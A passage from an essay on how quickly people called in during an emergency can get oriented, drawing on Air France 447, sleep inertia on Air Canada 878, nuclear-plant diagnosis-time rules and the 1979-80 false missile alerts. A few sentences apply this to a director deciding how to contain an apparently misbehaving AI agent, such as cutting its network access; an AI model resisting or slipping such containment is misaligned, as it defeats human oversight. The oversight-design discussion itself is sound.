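Even these times may be too short for the director's first call. Most of the programmers had worked on the code before, and many had written it. She doesn't have that advantage, and neither do programmers reviewing code written by an AI agent. But she also has less to do than they did, since the engineer can carry out whatever she decides.

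## Called in from rest: the captain of Air France 447, and sleep inertia

Programmers can usually put off changing anything until they have found their place, but the captain of Air France flight 447 had little time to find his. On 1 June 2009, he returned from a break two minutes and 46 seconds before the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation bureau, BEA, reconstructs those minutes from flight recorders that search teams raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

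The captain was in much the same position as the director. He had the authority and knew the system, and he was resting elsewhere when a colleague called. Unlike her, he had been following events until about nine minutes earlier. He re-entered the cockpit at about 2:11:42 a.m. universal time, with two minutes and 46 seconds left in the flight. BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling, so he needed longer than that to get oriented, and nobody can say how much longer.

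### The handover and the call

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots so that they could take turns resting. Shortly before 2:00 the captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, woke the more experienced of his two copilots to take over the captain's seat. The junior copilot, who was flying, briefed his colleague on the turbulence, the cloud, the warm air that kept them from climbing, and a failed data connection with controllers in Dakar. The captain listened, then left at about 2:02.

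The captain left to rest as the plane was about to cross the belt of storms near the equator. Waiting until it was through would have delayed his rest by only about fifteen minutes, but most of the airline's captains rested at that point in the flight. Air France's manual required a captain to say, before a long absence, when the pilots should call him back. This captain left no specific instructions for the crossing and put the junior copilot in charge only by implication.

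At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds had dropped sharply, but the engines and controls worked. Pilots can handle this fault by holding a set nose angle and engine power, then looking up more exact values in a table. Instead, the junior copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to descend, then went back to working out what had failed. At 2:10:50 he began calling the captain. One second later the stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice at the start, began sounding continuously.

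A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but the junior copilot kept raising it.

### What the captain could see and hear

The captain returned to the cockpit 52 seconds after the first call. In the table, the middle column comes from the flight recorders and the right-hand column is inference.

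| Time | On the recorders | What the captain probably had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:51 to 2:11:42 | The stall warning sounds without a break | The warning and the shaking of the aircraft, as he approached the cockpit |
| 2:11:42 | He re-enters the cockpit | A nose raised by about 15 degrees |
| Next few seconds | All the recorded speeds become invalid, the stall warning stops, and the aircraft passes 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Nearly the same altitude as when he left, but dropping fast |
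| 2:12:02 | The junior copilot says he has no more displays, and the senior one says they have no valid indications | No airspeed he could trust |
| About 2:12:17 | The junior copilot pushes the nose down, the speeds become valid again and the stall warning restarts | An alarm that began as the nose came down |
| 2:13:32 | The junior copilot says they are about to reach 10,000 feet | Less than a minute left |
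| 2:14:17 | The ground proximity alarm sounds | Eleven seconds left |

The readings made sense together only if the captain already suspected a stall. An airliner with its nose up and its engines near full power normally climbs, but this one was falling. When the recording ended, it was moving forward at 107 knots and down at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, so it was descending at about 45 degrees with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. The angle of attack would have explained this, but the cockpit had no display for it.

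The stall warning was even more misleading. The aircraft's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without a valid reading the warning stops. It therefore went silent when the stall was deep and came back when the junior copilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling back, which silenced it again. *Transcripts detail the final moments of flight from Rio* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes a transcript from a flying instructor's book, according to which the warning sounded 75 times during the emergency. If the captain was awake and close enough, he had heard it for nearly a minute by the time he entered the cockpit, and it stopped about three seconds later.

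His colleagues could not tell him much. They said they had lost control, and the senior copilot added that he did not understand the situation and that they had "tried everything". Neither mentioned the stall warning. BEA inferred from the captain's remarks that he had not recognised the stall either and was going by the nose angle and engine power. In a copy of his words on a pilots' forum, *AF 447 Thread No. 5*, he tells the others to level the wings and use the rudder pedals. This is weak evidence, but the instructions would make sense from someone who thought the main problem was that the aircraft kept rolling to one side.

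The recorders captured the voices, the alarms and about 1,300 measurements from the aircraft. They did not film the instrument panel or store the speed on the right-hand display, so nobody knows exactly what the captain saw or where he looked. BEA's statement that he "certainly" noticed the shaking and the raised nose is a judgment about what any pilot would notice. BEA's *CVR Transcript* begins with a warning that a voice recording only partially reflects the events and atmosphere in a cockpit. BEA also repeated its request that regulators require a camera facing the instruments.

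### Why he did not understand

The BEA partly blames the noise. The stall warning alternated with an alarm for leaving the set altitude, and the copilots talked over both while the captain was trying to read the instruments. But his main difficulty was having missed the sequence of events. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to question the copilots about the past minute and a half, and the BEA thinks the urgency and the stress in the senior copilot's voice kept him from doing so. His own memory of the flight was of a calm cruise at 35,000 feet, which didn't help him understand what was happening.

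The copilots had been there throughout and understood no more than the captain did. They had been supervising an autopilot, which leaves people less ready to take over, and its disconnection startled them. The screen that lists failures showed one message after another, but none indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The junior copilot may have thought they were flying too fast, because pilots learn to associate shaking with overspeed as well as with a stall. A guidance display that vanished and reappeared also indicated that he should raise the nose. Neither man had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle false airspeeds there.

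When BEA looked at earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, it found that almost all the crews that heard a stall warning had considered it surprising and irrelevant, which suggests the problem wasn't just one bad crew. BEA's explanation is that people act on their mental picture of a situation. To absorb a warning that doesn't fit, they have to take that picture apart and build another, which is slow and uses up attention the crew needs for flying.

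### More time or a better briefing

The captain probably returned too late to help recover the aircraft. BEA says in one passage that at about 2:12 an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered it, but in another that it was doubtless already too late when he returned. Either way, he had almost no time to orient himself.

An earlier call would have given the captain more time. The senior copilot waited 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected before calling him. If he had called at once and the captain had again taken 52 seconds, the captain would have arrived at 2:10:57, when the aircraft was still climbing and the stall warning had started six seconds earlier. A firm push on the controls could still have recovered the aircraft. The captain might not have ordered one, though, since the two copilots heard the same warning and did not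 respond to it.

The briefing before the captain left probably made little difference. BEA criticised its vagueness but found no fault in it that would have changed what followed if corrected. A better briefing on his return might have helped. Someone could have told him, "Airspeeds failed, autopilot dropped out, we climbed to thirty-eight thousand, then the stall warning sounded for a minute, and now we're falling at ten thousand feet a minute." That takes about 11 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. It includes no diagnosis, but a captain with 11,000 hours might have supplied one himself.

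The copilots would have had to notice these things first, and they may never have taken in the warning. A frightened colleague can only pass on what he has noticed and thinks is important. The engineer who rings the director may leave out the decisive fact because he has dismissed it as a false alarm. She would do well to ask him what happened, in order, before she asks what he thinks is going on. If an alert has stopped, she should also ask whether the problem ended or the data stopped arriving.

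### What waking does

The captain may not have been asleep when the copilot called, since he had been gone for only nine minutes. The BEA could not find out how the crew had slept in Rio and heard no signs of fatigue on the recording. So we can't tell from the accident how much harder it is to get oriented after being woken, which matters because the director will almost certainly have been asleep.

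Sleep inertia is the temporary impairment of thinking and movement that people have just after waking. They are confused and disoriented, and they take longer to ignore irrelevant things they see. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11F0012*, about an incident on an Air Canada flight, summarises the research. Sleep inertia usually lasts 1 to 15 minutes, though some effects can persist for 30 minutes or longer. It can be worse after longer naps, after waking from slow-wave sleep (the deepest stage), in people who are short of sleep or have been awake for a long time, and at the low point of the body clock, which for most people is in the middle of the night. In one study, people reacted faster after 20-minute naps than after 50- or 80-minute naps. These findings cover how long the impairment lasts, but not how much it worsens people's decisions.

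### Air Canada 878

The incident took place over the Atlantic in January 2011, on a night flight from Toronto to Zurich. The first officer, who had 12,000 flying hours, told the captain that he needed a rest and went to sleep in his seat. Air Canada allowed such naps for up to 40 minutes. A flight attendant was supposed to call the cockpit when the nap ended, and the pilot who had slept was then to have at least 15 minutes without duties, followed by a briefing. The pilots did not tell the flight attendant about the nap, and the first officer slept for 75 minutes, until the captain's radio call woke him at 1:55.

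A military transport aircraft was approaching from the opposite direction, 1,000 feet below. The captain pointed it out so that it would not startle the first officer, who looked for it and at first mistook Venus for an aircraft. The captain repeated that the traffic was straight ahead and below. When the first officer saw it, he thought it was above them and descending, and he pushed the control column forward with 80 pounds of force, more than three times what he needed to override the autopilot. The captain pulled back at once. The aircraft had dropped 400 feet, and then climbed to 400 feet above its assigned altitude before levelling off. The movement injured 14 passengers and two flight attendants.

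The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the first officer was probably suffering from strong sleep inertia, because he had slept past the limit, at night, after interrupted sleep the night before. This too is an inference. Nobody recorded his sleep stages, and the voice recorder kept only two hours, so it had overwritten the event by the time they landed. Even a pilot who is wide awake has trouble judging the height of an oncoming light in the dark. In simulator tests, observers could not detect vertical movement until the aircraft were 15 seconds apart, which at their closing speed is less than four nautical miles.

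Still, sleep inertia explains the error better than darkness does. The investigators knew of no illusion that makes an oncoming aircraft seem to move the opposite way, and the instrument in front of him showed the traffic below. An alert pilot would probably have trusted it, especially after the captain had told him the same thing twice. The captain's briefing was short and correct, so a good briefing may not be enough for someone who woke a minute or two ago.

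The other Air Canada pilots the investigators interviewed knew the term sleep inertia but not how badly it could affect them. They believed the 15 minutes after a nap were for catching up on the state of the flight, but the airline's procedure treated waking up and then getting oriented as separate steps. On-call staff who are woken by phone generally have to do both at once.

The Canadian evidence doesn't support coffee or bright light as a remedy for sleep inertia. Air Canada's training recommended caffeine for general fatigue, which is a different problem. Coffee usually takes at least 15 minutes to work, and most sleep inertia would have faded by then, although the coffee might help the director later in the night. Pilots flying to Europe do feel less sleepy at dawn, but their body clocks are also recovering by then, so daylight can't be the whole reason. The cockpit lights on flight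 878 were fully on when the first officer woke up, and their only clear effect was to make it harder to see out.

### Paged at three in the morning

The director has most of the risk factors. Three in the morning is close to the low point of the body clock, and she may have had too little sleep that week. Slow-wave sleep comes mostly in the first few hours of the night, so a call at three is probably worse for her if she went to bed at one than at ten.

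Her sleep inertia fades while she gets to her laptop and reads, so its full duration can't simply be added to her orientation time. Suppose, as before, that she needs four minutes to reach her screen and, when fully awake, 12 to read the 3,000-word incident channel. Suppose also that she reads at half speed until the inertia has gone. Half speed is a guess to show the arithmetic, as the research gives no such figure.

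| Assumption about waking | Minutes after the call when she finishes reading |
|---|---|
| No sleep inertia | 16 |
| Half speed for the first 15 minutes | 21.5 |
| Half speed for the first 30 minutes | 28 |
| No reading for 15 minutes, then full speed, as in Air Canada's procedure | 27 |

On these assumptions, waking adds between 5.5 and 12 minutes. If the agent finishes copying the data ten minutes after the call, she has six minutes at the screen. At half speed, she reads 750 words in that time instead of 1,500.

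The first officer's mistake suggests that errors may be a bigger problem than delay, because he acted quickly and forcefully on a wrong picture of the situation. He did little lasting damage to the flight because the captain was awake, was watching the same traffic on his display and could pull the controls back. The engineer can correct the director in the same way only if he can undo her decision. He can reconnect an agent after cutting off its network access, but he can't restore the memory of a cluster that she has told him to shut down.

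## Nuclear plants: the minutes that safety rules allow for diagnosis

The captain of flight 447 had less than three minutes to diagnose the problem before the aircraft crashed, but the designers of a nuclear plant have some choice about how much time its crew will get. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling water. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, pumps can replace it from a tank, and a bigger tank gives the crew more time. Regulators therefore have to decide how long a crew needs to understand an accident, and the plant has to stay safe without the crew's help for that long.

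The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 showed what can happen if people step in too early. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system was too full and cut the flow within minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

### The 30-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors the usual rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, the safety systems should start automatically, and the plant should need no human help for those 30 minutes. ONR strongly expects new plants to meet this standard. An existing plant can rely on earlier action by its operators if the owner shows that automating it would not be reasonably practicable.

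The time allowed for diagnosis runs from when the instruments show that a safety system is needed to the earliest moment at which the plant's safety analysis may assume that the operators act. In that time, a trained crew already in the control room has to notice the problem, follow how it develops, diagnose it and plan a response. ONR wants the estimate to include "some initial time for orientation", in which operators finish what they were doing, make sense of the situation and deal with a possible flood of alarms.

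Analysts estimate how long the crew needs before it is ready to act, and use that estimate or 30 minutes, whichever is longer. They then add the time the action takes. By this count, the action must be finished before the last moment when the safety system could still bring the plant to a safe state.

Suppose a crew needs 18 minutes to diagnose a leak and six to open the right valves, and cooling must start by minute 45. The analysts allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, so they count the valves as open at minute 36, nine minutes before the deadline. If diagnosis took 41 minutes, the valves would open at minute 47, two minutes too late, and the owner would have to change the plant, perhaps by fitting a larger tank.

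ONR bases the 30 minutes on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand, and that the risk falls as they get time to think. The figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which ONR says would depend on the event, the plant and the support the operators have. The 30 minutes is therefore a safety margin that engineers agreed on, and it is weak evidence of how long anyone takes to get oriented.

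International bodies apply the 30-minute figure in slightly different ways. The Western European regulators' association counts the 30 minutes from the event, so if the instruments take four minutes to detect a fault, the crew has 26 left. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. When the control room sends someone out to turn a valve, ONR expects analysts not to use the 60 but to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis and then add the time for passing on the instruction, walking there and doing the work.

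Some jobs need less time for diagnosis. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, faces only a few possible faults and can deal with all of them by stopping the crane. A reactor crew has to tell apart many possible faults, some of which look alike at first.

The 30 minutes also applies only once per event. If new information arrives at minute 50, the owner still has to show that the crew has enough time for whatever it must do next, but ONR does not restart the 30 minutes. Someone who joins at minute 50 does not get a separate 30 minutes either.

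### The American search for a number

American engineers began drafting a time standard for operator actions in the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, later known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, covered only the actions a plant's design depends on, not those that are merely useful. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set minimum response times and a test for whether an operator could perform an action or it had to be automatic. The 1994 edition had separate calculations for diagnosis time and the time for operating the controls.

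The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission never turned this standard into a general requirement. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency took up the question in 1978 and assessed it in 1982. Its staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. Automating half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones would have cost about $72 million. The staff admitted that their cost-benefit comparison could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

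In 1995 NRC staff proposed to settle the matter by endorsing the 1994 standard. Their outside experts advised against it because the standard's technical basis was not available for review, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC then closed the question without a new rule, arguing that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

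The new procedures reduce how much a crew has to understand before acting. They start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators can restore cooling before they know which pipe has broken. This works because the engineers who wrote the procedures had already worked out which responses are safe whatever the cause.

The NRC still used the standard as guidance when a plant wanted to replace automatic equipment with people. In the 1990s it found that several plants had done this without enough thought. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes one case, Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. If a pipe breaks there, emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank, and operators must switch them to another source before the tank runs dry. The switch takes more than ten manual steps. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, leaving operators 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small break.

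NRC inspectors objected that the owner lacked adequate evidence that crews could manage this in the worst case, in which a valve fails to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not simulate that failure, so the crews who tested the new timing had never faced it. The owner had also not accounted for the time crews would lose to mistakes.

Tests at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota had shown that an emergency water intake might not supply enough water after an earthquake, so operators would have to shut off less important equipment. To allow them enough time, the owner assumed that a canal not designed to survive earthquakes would keep working for at least an hour. The NRC fined the owner.

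### The engineer ten minutes away

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required each shift to have a technical advisor, an engineer who could reach the control room within about ten minutes and help the operators work out what was happening. The NRC told plant owners that the advisor was the best short-term way to supply the competence it wanted, but it was open to alternatives. One plant's NRC licence required the advisor to have a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents.

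Like the director, the advisor has the knowledge and may be elsewhere when the trouble starts. But he is on duty, awake and trained for this particular plant. The crew also doesn't need his approval, so they can act while he is still reading the instruments.

The ten minutes cover only the advisor's arrival, and the requirement did not specify how long he then needs to get oriented. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, the agency encouraged owners in 1986 to merge the advisor's job with that of a senior operator. A senior operator on shift needs no time to arrive and has probably followed events from the beginning. For the same reason, he may share the crew's misunderstanding of the situation, which a newcomer might have questioned.

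Engineers and managers later gather in the plant's emergency centres to support the control room. American planning guidance from 1980 had extra staff arriving in two waves, about 30 and 60 minutes after the call. The NRC also wanted newcomers and operators to find the main facts quickly. Eisenhut's *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, sent to plant owners, required a safety parameter display, which gathers the most important readings in one place.

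### The diagnosis curve

Under a 30-minute rule, a crew counts as unready at minute 29 and ready at minute 30. That is good enough for sizing a tank, but risk analysts who estimate how often accidents will damage a reactor need a probability that changes gradually with time. The best-known attempt to provide one is a curve in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed for the NRC in 1983. The curve gives the probability that a control-room team has still not diagnosed an event after a given time.

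The clock starts at a clear sign that something is wrong, usually a group of alarms, and stops when the team has made the diagnosis. Risk analysts usually quote the version for ordinary conditions, known as the nominal curve, with these points:

| Minutes since the clear sign | Chance that the team has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
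| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

Between minute 10 and minute 30, the probability of failure falls tenfold every ten minutes. The next tenfold drop takes half an hour, and the one after that takes a day.

Suppose a crew must have a pump running 40 minutes after the first alarms, and starting it takes 10 minutes. That leaves 30 minutes for diagnosis, so the curve gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the diagnosis fails. If starting the pump takes 20 minutes because someone has to walk to another building, only 20 minutes are left for diagnosis and the chance rises to 1 in 100. The analyst then adds the chance that someone makes a mistake while starting the pump.

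These figures are less precise than they look. The handbook puts the uncertainty at 30 minutes at about a factor of ten either way, so the real chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The points came largely from expert judgment because there was little else to go on. An NRC report on operators found "virtually no objective data base" on how they behave in severe accidents, partly because such accidents were so rare. The 1980 draft by Swain and Guttmann had no table of diagnosis against time, and they thought its error rates adequate for comparing designs within a plant and for "gross comparisons" between plants.

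Simulators can fill only some of that gap. One NRC experiment measured operators' response times to test the draft time standard. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues compared a related method with operators' performance in simulator exams, but only for the steps after diagnosis, so this can't confirm the curve. The low end of the curve is nearly impossible to check, because researchers would need about 3,000 simulated accidents without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that crews fail less than once in 1,000 accidents. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they may not respond as they would in a real accident.

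Control rooms have also changed, and Kim, of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, revised a curve of this type to estimate diagnosis errors in digital ones. Kim used Bayesian inference, a statistical method that combines an earlier estimate with new data.

The NRC's newer methods rely less on the time available. In 2006 its commissioners asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each one, and one result was *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021). Methods in this family treat running out of time and misunderstanding the situation as separate ways to fail. To estimate the chance of running out of time, the analyst compares the time available with the range of times that crews need. If crews need 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of five, and their times follow a bell curve,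 about 2 per cent of them will need more than 30 minutes. That is about 20 times the failure chance on the 1983 curve for 30 minutes.

In the second approach, the analyst looks separately at each kind of mental work, such as detecting the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. One version, described by the NRC, has 20 factors that can make this work harder, including noise and poor visibility. This approach seems closer to how people fail, since a crew with a broken instrument can have plenty of time and still get the diagnosis wrong. But it still involves guesswork, because the error rates in the version for reactors at power came from a panel of experts, according to the NRC. When several teams of analysts applied the same methods to the same events in an American study, the NRC found that parts of the methods could be used in different ways, which could lead to different results.

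That version was also written for control-room crews who have trained together, with defined roles and set ways of working. The 1983 curve describes control-room teams too, so an outsider's time on it cannot be counted from the first alarm. An advisor who arrives ten minutes after the alarm has been in the room for 20 minutes by minute 30. Even if he got oriented as fast as the whole crew, his chance of not having a diagnosis by then would be 1 in 100 on the curve, ten times the crew's. The director arrives later still and has probably never practised this kind of incident.

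### When the automatic response is wrong

These rules rest on the principle that a plant must protect itself for as long as people need to understand what is happening to it. Engineers can often provide that time with a larger tank or a second pump, which is easier than speeding up diagnosis. Under the assumptions behind Item B-17 and the 1983 curve, a crew needs about an hour to reduce its chance of failing to diagnose the event to 1 in 10,000, the chance of failure assumed for automatic controls. Both numbers are rough, and they measure different kinds of failure, but the comparison shows why regulators prefer to rely on machinery early in an event.

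But machinery can fail too. At Indian Point 3 in New York in December 1992, a routine test that staff ran only twice a year showed that a backup system was missing a required 40-second delay. The NRC reported that the fault would have prevented safety equipment from starting automatically in a real emergency.

A correct automatic response can also make a situation harder to understand. At Palo Verde 2 in Arizona in March 1993, a tube broke in one of the plant's steam generators, where radioactive water from the reactor heats clean water to make steam. The crew had to find out which generator was leaking before they could isolate it. The emergency system started pumping water into the reactor, as it should, but it also closed off the radiation monitors on the generators' drain lines, which would have helped locate the leak. Another monitor was defective, two had alarm levels set too high,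 and the crew did not follow the procedures properly. NRC's *LER Number 529/93-001* puts the delay in diagnosis at an hour. The crew isolated the broken generator three hours after the leak began. The 1983 curve gives a crew a 1 in 10,000 chance of still lacking a diagnosis after an hour. One case can't refute the curve, but this one shows how much the curve depends on working instruments.

Under ONR's approach, operators may start a safety system early during the first 30 minutes, and may repair or replace one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off or turn down a working system while the signal that started it continues. This restriction would have kept the water flowing at Three Mile Island. If the signal is false, however, operators cannot stop the unnecessary response until the signal clears.

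A nuclear plant can usually tolerate an unnecessary shutdown, because shutting down and cooling the reactor costs money but is seldom dangerous. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. In 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. Locking the controls for half an hour would only have made the crash more certain. Automatic protection can therefore cover the time people need for diagnosis only if there is a state in which it is safe to wait. For an AI agent, that might mean being cut off from the network.

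## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980: deciding on a short briefing

A British nuclear plant should need no action from its operators for the first 30 minutes of an accident. In 1980, a Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so the president would have had less time than that to find out whether an attack was real. He might well have been asleep when the warning came. The armed forces therefore kept specialists at the screens day and night, and had a procedure for telephoning their judgement to him.

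Several false alarms triggered this procedure in 1979 and 1980. Declassified memos record, often to the minute, when officials heard of a warning and when they knew it was false.

### From the sensors to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by the two senators to their colleagues, describes the procedure. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Because the two methods detect different things, a fault in one is unlikely to make both show the same false picture.

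The results went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) inside a mountain in Colorado, the bomber headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup in Maryland. NORAD analysed the data and sent its conclusions to the other three, which also received some of the sensor data directly. When anything looked like a threat, the posts conferred by telephone, and the conference could grow in up to three stages.

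| Conference | Who took part | What it dealt with | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Whether a detection might threaten North America | 1,622 times in 1979 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What the threat was, and how to protect aircraft and command posts | Four times from January 1979 to June 1980 |
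| Missile attack | All the senior officials, including the president | The response to an attack | Never |

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. But a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level, so there were probably only four.

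All the conferences had to fit into the missiles' flight time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, older radars gave about 15, and a system that watched for missiles from submarines near the coast gave three to seven. The president supposedly had three to seven minutes of the total time.

Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to threat assessment conferences for the White House. A conference in June 1978 lasted seven minutes (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), he told Brzezinski that a conference in March 1980 lasted five minutes and that he had joined it within a minute of its start.

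If the officials wait for radar to confirm the satellite warning, 15 minutes remain. A five-minute conference reduces that to ten, and if the president then takes seven, three remain for his order to reach the forces. Radar confirmation is valuable, but waiting for it uses up 40 to 50 per cent of the original warning time. If the missile comes from a submarine close to the coast, there may be no time for the conference.

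### A test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens began to show a mass attack. Software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the computers had somehow reached the live display, and the computers automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. The fullest account is a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

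NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack wasn't real, so they raised the alert and began checking. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and SAC had compared the warning with direct sensor data and found that they did not match. NORAD found the same mismatch after about a minute. Its display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no matching launches. By Brown's account, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and nobody called a missile attack conference. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

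Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report that missile bases did. The headline of a later National Security Archive posting is harder to reconcile with Brown's memo. According to the headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. But NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The six-minute figure depends on the accounts of Brown and NORAD, who both had an interest in making the system look sound.

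Finding the cause took far longer than finding the error. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on 9 November did not need to know the cause to decide whether missiles were coming, which was a much narrower question.

### A faulty chip

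NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each post. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed normal, so its staff couldn't see what the other posts' screens showed.

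The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timing of the main events. Hart and Goldwater add the time of day and what the officers said to one another.

| Minutes since the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The count soon reaches 200. SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of any launch. |
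| Under 2 | SAC sends its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Its screen later clears, and the crews shut the engines down but stay on board. |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles. The duty officer calls a missile display conference. |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles that have all already landed. The duty officer raises the conference to a threat assessment, and NORAD reports that there is no attack. |
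| 32 | The conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

The officers doubted the warning well before the conference ended. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people in the command posts had recognised it as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, they had good grounds, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

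It still took half an hour to end the alert, because the officers were searching for the source of the false data and had to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident. A conference at that level automatically started the launch of the Pacific forces' airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD had declared the warning false and stayed up for several hours.

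Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the 2s came back. SAC again started its engines, but NORAD immediately declared no confidence in the figures, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes, compared with 33 the first time. The staff had seen the fault before and some were looking for it, so they were closer to the director's position on her second call than on her first.

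### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who had heard it from Brzezinski. In the passage that the National Security Archive reprints, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski wanted confirmation of the launch and the targets before he called the president, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had reported no launches.

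The passage gives no date for the call, and writers disagree about when it happened. The Archive's 2012 briefing dates it to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), another version of Kimball's article, dates it to 9 November.

The June alarm fits the details better. It began at 2:26 a.m., and SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, which is close to the numbers in the story. The headline of the Archive's later posting also quotes Odom as having monitored that night's conference. But Odom normally joined only when the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. If Hart and Goldwater are right, staff at every command post were already convinced by then that the data were false, so he would have had little reason to report an all-out attack.

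Perhaps he passed on the numbers before he heard the doubts, or perhaps the official accounts make the night sound calmer than it was. The story may also have become more dramatic over 16 years, and since Odom took several calls of this kind, someone could have combined two of them in memory.

If the story is accurate, Brzezinski learned only two numbers and, at the last moment, that nothing else confirmed them. The passage mentions no answer to his question about targets. He was also probably still suffering from sleep inertia. By Gates's account, he was convinced that the United States had to hit back before he knew whether the attack was real, so his insistence on a further call, rather than his understanding of the situation, kept him from giving the president bad advice.

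### Why a few minutes were enough

The duty officers were well practiced. They held more than four missile display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, nearly all of them routine. Satellites recorded launches somewhere in the world almost every day (Odom, 1978, *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*), so the staff knew what a harmless launch looked like. When an alarm came, they were already at their screens and had only the alarm to explain.

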